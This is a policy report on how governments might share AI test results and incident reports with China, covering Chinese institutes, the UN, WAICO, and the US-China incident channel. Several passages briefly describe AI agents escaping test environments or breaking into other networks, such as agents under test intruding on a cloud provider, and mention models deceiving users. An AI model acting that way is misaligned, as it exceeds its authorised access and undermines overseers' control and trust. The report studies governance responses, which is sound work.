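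The Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to the British institute in its methods. It has published a framework with Concordia AI for managing severe risks, including biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication. It has also used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which would make a joint exercise fairly easy to set up. But the laboratory also develops its own models, which weakens it as a counterpart. Other Chinese companies might not want to show it their unreleased models, and a foreign government might not want to teach it new ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

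BAAI's experience with Singapore is an advantage, but its place on the Entity List makes it an awkward partner for Americans. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers points out that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI and that a listing is sure to discourage such contact. CAISI would need legal advice before exchanging even fairly ordinary test software with BAAI. The British institute would face less difficulty.

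The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has the most familiar name, since it calls itself Beijing-AISI. On the website of Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, it describes itself as serving Beijing while sharing its work with other cities and provinces. Zeng leads it and is also one of CnAISDA's listed experts, although the institute is not a member. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), it helped organise a symposium on frontier AI risks on 20 March 2026, where more than 50 experts from several countries discussed plans for a joint report. A foreign institute could reasonably approach it for evaluations or academic discussions, but as a municipal body it cannot represent China.

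None of these institutions passes all four tests on the public evidence. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are technically stronger than CnAISDA, and CAICT has a firmer place in the government, but neither has a published mandate to exchange sensitive results with foreigners. It may be most practical for a foreign institute to approach CnAISDA first, test an open-weight model with one of its members, and leave anything confidential to the two governments.

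Incident notices would probably need a different partner. The China Cyberspace Security Association has set up an AI committee, with Lu Wei, vice director of the National Internet Emergency Response Center, as its first chairman. JW Insights' *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* names senior figures from BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as vice chairs. The emergency centre seems a more natural place than a university to send a message that an AI agent is attacking a network.

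China may also still be deciding who should do what. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to swiftly establish a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). He evidently considered that system still incomplete more than two years after the Third Plenum. Whichever body runs it will probably hold the test results and incident reports that foreign institutes most want, and CnAISDA would then need that body's permission to share them.

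## Which venues does China prefer or run itself?

CnAISDA exists for contacts with foreign research institutes. For dealings with other governments, Beijing prefers the United Nations and, since July 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded in Shanghai. So far these venues have mostly been used for statements of intent, published research and offers of training. In 2025 a Chinese action plan proposed shared safety-testing platforms and a global system for sharing threat information, but WAICO's announced priorities include neither.

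### Why Beijing favours the United Nations

Beijing publicly argues for fairness in AI governance. In a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) resubmitted its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative describes governing AI as a common task for all countries and calls on governments to build consensus through dialogue and give development and safety equal weight. It also supports talks within the UN framework on creating an international body to govern AI. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argues that governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation.

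The 2025 World Internet Conference report makes the more practical argument that AI risks cross borders, so no country or region can contain them with its own rules or escape their effects. This is a good argument for wide membership but not for the UN in particular, since any organisation open to all states could offer the same coverage.

China has other reasons to like the UN that its officials have less cause to publicize. It doesn't need an invitation to take part, as it does in the institute network. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries, many of them on good terms with Beijing. A text that nearly 200 governments can accept will rarely require any of them to reveal much.

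Critics focus on influence. The US delegation, which voted against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, objected to giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might sway. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) traces WAICO back through documents China had issued at its annual AI conference since 2024. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the US-China rivalry with the Cold War. He argues that influence and soft power count in such a contest, as well as money and speed, and that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat".

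The critics and Beijing could both be right about China's motives, since a government can sincerely want developing countries to have a larger say and also expect them to agree with it fairly often. For transparency, the motive matters less than a forum's disclosure rules. A forum in which China had great influence could still be useful to other governments if it required its members, including China, to disclose something.

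### What the UN texts ask of states

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American one, in March, was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, in July, was about international cooperation on capacity-building. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each government supported the other's text. The resolutions differed somewhat in emphasis, but both were about development.

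Neither resolution is binding, and neither includes a request for states to report on their models. The 2025 resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no such request either. It sets out how the two bodies work, and governments decide what to tell them.

China's 2025 action plan called for an early start to both the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to Concordia AI. The dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues describe it as the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI. It drew more than 1,500 submissions. Most of the non-government groups that made submissions put safety first, while governments preferred capacity-building. Secretary-General António Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He also said more than 20 member states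 had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

The governments have this preference because most of them have no frontier developer to regulate and no test results to exchange. They want access to the technology, so a forum in which every state has an equal voice will spend much of its time on access. A government can use the dialogue to describe its tests or accidents, but is not required to.

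### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at WAIC, the yearly AI conference in Shanghai. The conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which contains 13 proposals covering innovation, infrastructure, safety and other areas. Several of the safety proposals would have created transparency channels. A year later, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, described what WAICO would focus on. It included few of the action plan's safety proposals.

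| Proposal in the 2025 Action Plan | What it could carry | Among WAICO's announced priorities in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared platforms for safety tests that countries mutually recognise | Test methods, perhaps results | No |
| Global framework for sharing threat information | Warnings, perhaps incident notices | No |
| Risk assessment and emergency response | Risk assessments, perhaps incident notices | No |
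| International exchanges on safety practices | Test methods | Partly: "best practices", but not specifically on safety |
| Safety guidelines for open-source communities | Test methods and safeguards | Partly: support for open-source AI, without mention of safety |

The first proposal is the most ambitious. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test as if it had run the test itself. A regulator would be unwise to do that without seeing how the foreign tester worked and what the model did, so a serious scheme would need more openness than China has agreed to in any summit text.

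The plan's authority is uncertain. It does not name a government body to carry it out, and Concordia AI points out that it appeared under the conference's name and did not come directly from the central government. However, the 2025 World Internet Conference report counts the plan among China's own policy documents and cites a copy on the foreign ministry's website. A foreign diplomat could therefore quote the plan to Chinese officials as their policy, but would not know which office to ask about progress.

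### From proposal to organisation

Li's proposal was vague at first. Official media listed three goals for the organisation: more cooperation on innovation, a narrower AI gap between rich and poor countries, and better coordinated governance. Its seat would "tentatively" be in Shanghai. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited others to help design it at a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China was stepping up preparations by June 2026, when the government released a white paper on global governance.

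Xi announced WAICO's creation at the conference on 17 July 2026, the day after 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Botswana's Daily News reported that he described it as a major move to answer the call of the Global South (developing countries) and an important milestone in the history of AI (*Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

The 29 founding signatories included Russia, Brazil, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Venezuela, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Graylin and colleagues also list Belarus, Serbia and Cuba. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) describes all 29 as Global South countries, but that label hardly fits Russia, Belarus or Serbia.

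Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. None of the original 29 or these eight was a major Western democracy.

China then became the first country to ratify the agreement, through the National People's Congress Standing Committee's decision of 6 November, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China would work to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). By then, WAICO had a treaty and a long list of signatories but was not yet fully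 operating.

### What WAICO's agreement provides for

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says WAICO aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives. According to SESEC, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers.

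Sun and Zhou describe three priorities:

- Capacity-building comes first, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, so that developing countries gain equally from AI.
- WAICO will match countries that have AI resources with countries that need them, and encourage industrial cooperation and open-source development.
- It will support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024.

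Policy exchanges and joint research could cover frontier risk, but this account includes no provision for exchanging test results or reporting incidents. Sun and Zhou also report an assurance that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. Members could decide that a duty to report incidents was a necessary constraint, but a government that joined because of that assurance might well object.

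The Council's power to create working groups matters more than its present list of priorities, because the Council could probably start a group on incidents or testing without a new treaty. It is unclear how much such a group would learn about frontier models, since China is almost certainly the only member with several developers near the frontier and would have to supply most of the information about unreleased models. But many other members are likely to use Chinese open-weight models in schools, offices and public services, and their officials might see failures that testers in Beijing had missed.

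### Rival or complement to the UN?

China calls for the UN to lead on AI, but WAICO is outside the UN system. It is also somewhat awkward for China to complain about fragmented governance while founding another organisation. China responds that WAICO follows the UN Charter and will explore cooperation with the UN. Guterres attended the signing, which at least suggests that he did not see WAICO as an attack on the UN.

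Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues describe two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive one, it is a parallel body through which China can set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN produces anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO offers much the same things as the proposed Global Fund for AI, so the two could join forces. Graylin, who wrote that part of the analysis, thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intent and the complementary one is right about what WAICO does.

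The second half of that judgement is better supported, since the published priorities closely resemble the UN's. The claim about intent is plausible but harder to test. Signs of it would include WAICO technical standards that worked best with Chinese models or chips, or a refusal to let UN programmes use WAICO's training centres.

Graylin recommends that other governments engage with WAICO, perhaps as observers or by taking part in technical work on evaluation standards. For a government interested in transparency, observer status looks like an easy way to learn whether members discuss tests and incidents at all, since an observer would not have to endorse their decisions. The main drawback is that Beijing could present a Western observer as evidence of WAICO's legitimacy.

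### The World Internet Conference's survey of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) is the most direct treatment of incident reporting to come from a Chinese-run venue. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing, published the academic report in November 2026. The report assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators across six dimensions and public information up to 31 August 2026. It looks for arrangements that an outsider could verify, in areas such as law, institutions, standards, evaluation, incident reporting and international cooperation.

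Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical safety and evaluation, verification, and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven of the 24) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The same was true of controls on how organisations deploy AI, and of governance for data, supply chains and open-source software. The report also identifies clear gaps in emergency response and in exchanging risk information across borders, including joint exercises.

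The report presents its main findings for the group as a whole, and warns against treating the sample as a ranking of countries or a judgement on any of them. This probably made the report easier to publish through a venue in Beijing. It also means that American and Chinese officials cannot use the headline figure to learn whether the other country has a working system for reporting incidents.

Because the survey relies on public information, it would also miss a confidential hotline that works well between two governments, and it could give a country credit for a published reporting procedure that nobody has ever used. The figure of under 30 percent is therefore better evidence of what governments have announced than of what they would do in an emergency. It is still discouraging, because a company that finds a problem needs to know whom to tell, and a secret procedure would not help it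 much.

The report's definitions would be useful to anyone designing a channel. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure leads to harm, such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. If an agent escaped from a test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, that would be a near miss but probably not an incident. The indicator sensibly covers both, because a system that collected only incidents would lose some of the most valuable warnings.

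The report recommends that countries share evidence about risks, records of who was accountable, and information about the response. It also recommends that they coordinate their safety tests, so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it, and check over time whether developers keep their safety commitments. For risks whose effects could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit supported similar measures in a statement that China did not join. The report states that it does not represent any country's position, so it is not a sign that Beijing has changed its mind.

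Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent were among those who contributed content or comments to the report, but no leading American developer did. American developers, but no Chinese ones, reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Everyone on this report's writing team worked at a Chinese institution, although foreign contributors included the British Standards Institution, the French safety organisation SaferAI and UNESCO's office for East Asia. It is unclear whether the Chinese companies gave the writers any unpublished information.

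The conference's earlier report used the OECD's incident monitor, which collects cases from the news, to show an increase from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that growth must reflect greater press interest in AI, but researchers depend on such sources when governments do not report incidents. A Chinese-led team therefore used the OECD's data, even though no Chinese organisation has submitted a report to the OECD's framework for developers.

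### APEC, where both powers are members

Unlike WAICO, APEC includes the United States. China chaired the forum in 2026. Tanner and colleagues noted that it planned a series of APEC digital meetings in Shanghai that summer. China hosted the leaders in Shenzhen in November.

APEC is not well suited to exchanging sensitive information. Its 21 members join as economies and make voluntary commitments by consensus, so APEC leaders cannot oblige a member to report a test or an accident. The AI initiative they adopted in Gyeongju in 2025, which covers 2026 to 2030, is mainly about growth, skills and infrastructure. APEC is more useful for transparency because it regularly brings Chinese and American officials together, with an agenda that neither side has to defend at home as a concession.

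### Development aid, influence or information about risk?

China's offers of help are much more specific than its plans for sharing information about risk. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries. According to *Beyond competition* (2026), a collection of commentaries in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, China will also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the League of Arab States and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The president of Kazakhstan proposed a network of AI schools under WAICO.

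On this evidence, WAICO is for now mainly a channel for development aid, and aid usually brings influence. Officials who learn to build public services on Chinese models will probably find it easier to keep using those models, and may prefer technical standards that suit the models. American or European aid would bring influence in the same way, and this influence doesn't make the training less useful to the people who receive it.

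Aid could also help countries find and report AI risks. A country without trained evaluators may not notice that a model's safeguards fail in its main language, and a country without a response team has nobody to report an attack. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make capacity-building one of their five areas for joint action partly for this reason, and want more countries to have access to evaluation tools and case studies. If WAICO taught some of its 5,000 trainees to test models and record failures, its members would eventually have findings to share with one another. Published descriptions of the programme emphasise access and applications, so it is too early to assume that it will teach these skills.

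Some Chinese experts would like to go further. Graylin found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international safety evaluation standard, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. He called it the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he had encountered. Participants in another session discussed a common classification of AI incidents, a standard reporting form, and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. Countries could adopt these without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

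These ideas came from conversations at a conference, and none is yet Chinese policy. But a shared form with a separate field for each kind of harm would reduce the confusion over the word 安全, because a government that cared mainly about political content could not report a banned answer and a cyberattack under the same heading.

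## Do direct US-China talks and unofficial dialogues fill the gap?

Direct talks have let the United States and China make promises to each other about AI, but there is little public evidence that they have used the talks to exchange test results or incident reports. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. By early December neither had publicly defined an incident or named the office that would receive a warning. Other countries do not see what the two governments tell each other in private. Unofficial dialogues among scientists have produced more detailed proposals, but no government has to follow them.

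### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent a team of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

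Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, whereas Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as climate talks had once done. China's science ministry, internet regulator and industry ministry took part only in supporting roles. Brookings describes the talks as being about military uses of AI, while Fudan University describes them as being about AI risks and global governance.

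That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in Concordia AI's newsletter, treats this as a product of the Geneva talks. The statement was fairly easy to make, since neither country had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system to verify compliance. It also does not rule out AI that filters warnings or suggests options to the human who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whose views the article summarises, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He would prefer agreement on "red lines" and detailed rules for assessing risk, and would bring in Britain, France and Russia.

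Official talks then stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving and how many incidents had involved frontier systems.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrow purpose, to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

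### Two versions of one agreement

Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. The talks took place alongside trade negotiations in New York (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), or "What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", the whole meeting between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice Premier He Lifeng lasted eight hours, so AI probably took up only a few hours.

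Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and each government published its own account of what they agreed. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
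| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Five days after the summit, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). Beijing has not adopted the new term, and in the Chinese account of the two leaders' November meeting, Xi refers to artificial intelligence even though Trump refers to superintelligence.

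This difference is mostly harmless, because the American government uses the new term, "superintelligence", for AI in general. It could cause trouble if lawyers ever had to interpret the texts, since many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that an ordinary chatbot's failure did not qualify. The difference in dates matters even less, although the American wording would have allowed an earlier meeting.

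The serious problem is that neither September text defines which AI incidents would trigger an alert. At the New York talks, the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), but neither text includes that condition. It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

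Huxiu recounts a case from a CNN report that shows how much depends on the definition of an AI incident. During the war with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst reportedly used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter. The AI error nearly caused a military confrontation, although it involved no hacking or escaped model. It could count as an AI incident, as a matter for the separate agreement on military crisis communications that the two sides planned to sign (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)), or as neither.

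Huxiu suggests that the near miss led to the September agreement, noting that CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. But Chen had reported the plan for talks two weeks before CNN's story, so publicity about the ship cannot explain why the talks took place, though it may have made the incident channel seem more urgent.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear from public evidence whether their officials also held the planned dialogue session.

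Expectations had been fairly high. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), includes one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The account names four officials who joined Xi: Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming. It does not mention a dialogue session, the incident channel or testing practices. This is weak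 evidence that no session took place, because a summary of a leaders' meeting could easily omit talks that officials held elsewhere in the city.

Five days later, a caption in a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November (Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, or "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). There may have been no session by then, or an editor may have reused September's wording. A simpler possibility is that the "next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting, as Yonhap had suggested in September. If so, the exchange did happen, but between two presidents and a few senior officials, with no known role for the people who test models.

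An exchange of testing practices would be fairly safe for both governments if it kept to general methods and left out dangerous test tasks. The United States would probably learn more from it than China would. Chinese officials can already read the guidance and joint reports of the institute network, which includes the United States, whereas the leading Chinese developers have published no safety frameworks. So far, however, Bessent's remark is only a prediction.

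After Shenzhen, Bessent described a different result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his claim that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "no major military operation". The second phrase would leave a small drone strike outside the agreement. The Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Until Beijing confirms the military part, other governments should treat it as only the American account of the conversation.

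Competition continued throughout. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" in the interview about the military agreement. According to Huxiu, Greer had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. Keeping chip controls out of the talks has probably helped the talks survive, though China may not accept that arrangement indefinitely.

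### What a usable incident notice would need

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?"). A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so both sides planned to deal with specific problems in November. The article listed issues the talks should settle, including which events to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. A working channel also needs a named office in each government.

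| Element | What the two sides need to decide | What is publicly settled |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which events require a notice | Nothing beyond "incidents" |
| Sender | Who may issue a notice, and who must tell that office first | Each government, but no office named |
| Receiver | Who answers at any hour and can act | The other government, but no office named |
| Time limit | How soon the first notice is due | Nothing |
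| Minimum content | Which facts every notice contains | Nothing |

Suppose an agent under test at an American company breaks into a Chinese cloud provider, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's engineers or the victim would notice first, and Washington could not warn anyone until the company told it. California's SB 53 might require a report, but it would go to a California authority, and someone would then have to pass it to the federal office that runs the channel. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could move first and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly. But California cannot commit Washington to forwarding the incident reports the state collects.

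Under the American proposal, the threshold for giving notice is a threat to national security, so someone would have to decide whether the break-in met it. Huxiu identifies this as the main disagreement, because China does not want the United States alone to define such a threat. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar point in May, when she favoured mutual exchange on incident reporting but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined by itself (Concordia AI). A threshold based on observable facts would cause fewer arguments. For example, the two sides could agree that a notice is due whenever an AI agent is operating on a network in the other country without its developer's control. A threshold set too low would make serious warnings hard to spot among trivial ones, but the two sides could raise it after a few months of practice.

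A deadline also has to suit its purpose. SB 53's ordinary deadline of 15 days works for keeping records, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. It would be better to require a short notice almost immediately and a fuller one later. The first notice would need to cover what happened, when it began, whether it was still going on, which systems it might reach and whom to call. It would not need to describe the model's design or the weakness the agent exploited.

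The most valuable line in the notice might be a statement that nobody intended the event. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. But a real attacker would also call the event an accident. The sender could make the claim more believable by including something the receiver could check, such as the network addresses the agent was using. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own logs and block the agent, whether or not they believed the explanation.

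None of this works without staff on both sides. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's department leads for the United States, but CAISI, in the Commerce Department, evaluates models. Huxiu noted in September that no Chinese body had clearly taken responsibility for the channel.

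Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. Judging by the public record, even the channel was incomplete two months after the leaders agreed to it. The two governments may have settled more in private, and they have good reasons to keep a duty officer's telephone number secret. But they could publish the threshold and the time limit without much risk, and developers would need to know both to report on time.

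### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial talks between US and Chinese experts, known as Track II dialogues, began before the governments' own talks. Participants can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on terminology, which could help official delegations avoid misunderstanding each other.

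The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together mainly senior computer scientists from China and the West. They met in Shanghai in July 2025, after earlier meetings in England, Beijing and Venice. More than 20 people endorsed the resulting statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao, a leading figure in CnAISDA. They warned that people might lose control of advanced AI systems, and cited signs that some models already deceive their users.

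The signatories asked governments to require thorough internal checks and independent evaluations from developers before they deploy powerful models. They said that if a model crossed an important danger threshold, its developer should explain the risks to the government and, where appropriate, to the public. They also called for red lines that countries could verify, and for an international body where national safety authorities would share information about risks and develop common tests. These proposals go further than any summit text China has signed, and Yao and other prominent Chinese scientists supported them.

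The Singapore Consensus came from a larger meeting in April 2025, when Singapore's government helped to bring together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wired reported that experts from safety institutes in several countries, including the United States, Britain and China, also took part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. It also identifies work that rivals could share because all of them would benefit, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

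Because the document is about research, it does not require governments or companies to disclose anything. Its practical value probably came from who attended the meeting. Singapore belongs to the institute network and China does not, so the meeting let Chinese researchers discuss evaluation with people from the network without anyone having to decide whether China should join.

Evidence that unofficial talks influence governments is suggestive at best. In May 2026 Xiao, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, publicly proposed a communication mechanism for AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to create one four months later. But the idea had other supporters. In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI called on governments worldwide to set up secure channels (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)), and American negotiators proposed an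 alert system in New York.

The evidence that shared scientific work reaches Chinese policy circles is slightly better. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report to argue that managing risks from general-purpose AI had become a global issue. But governments have not created the body that the Shanghai signatories wanted, and neither the institute network nor WAICO yet does that body's intended work.

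### Can two governments do this for everyone?

The best argument for two-party talks is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The Chinese think tank's essay even claimed that only these two countries can drive the world towards effective governance. Two governments can also discuss military AI, which the UN's scientific panel may not cover, and can keep secrets more easily than a large group. A direct line to Beijing is clearly better than a committee for an urgent warning about an agent on a Chinese network.

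But the next victim may be in a third country. If a Chinese or American AI agent disrupted hospitals in Indonesia, the September texts would not require anyone to tell the Indonesian government. Indonesian officials would not even know whether the US and China had already notified each other about an earlier failure of the same model. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* describes a broader worry that the new US-China relationship could become a bargain made without consulting the other countries it affects.

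Chinese commentators and American officials disagree about whether the talks should lead to anything wider. Cai argued that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted more countries to have a voice. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The talks may appeal to officials in Washington partly because they involve only two countries.

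The two governments could still help others without creating a new organisation. They could publish their definition of an incident and a blank reporting form for other pairs of countries to copy, while keeping the notices themselves secret. They could also agree to alert a third country whenever an incident threatened its networks. Both steps would be compatible with Kratsios's position because neither would give an international body authority over American companies.

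Direct talks are also fragile because they depend heavily on the two leaders. Official US-China talks on AI were suspended between 2024 and 2026, while two full editions of the International AI Safety Report came out with Chinese advisers and the UN created its scientific panel. The current dialogue relies on a series of meetings between Trump and Xi, and the next was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A dispute over Taiwan or chips could interrupt the talks again, perhaps just when one side had an incident to report.

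## What do other governments learn about AI developed in China?

Other governments learn most about Chinese AI by downloading and testing it. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, and since 2025 the American, British and Japanese institutes have published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). These tests did not require China to belong to any transparency channel. Chinese laboratories and companies also publish some risk research and test scores. But foreign governments still have almost no information about Chinese models before release, developers' internal use of them, incidents or military work.

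### What foreign testers have found

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the evaluation compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The American models won on nearly all of them, by the widest margins in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found that, compared with the American models, DeepSeek's cost more, were far less resistant to attacks, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

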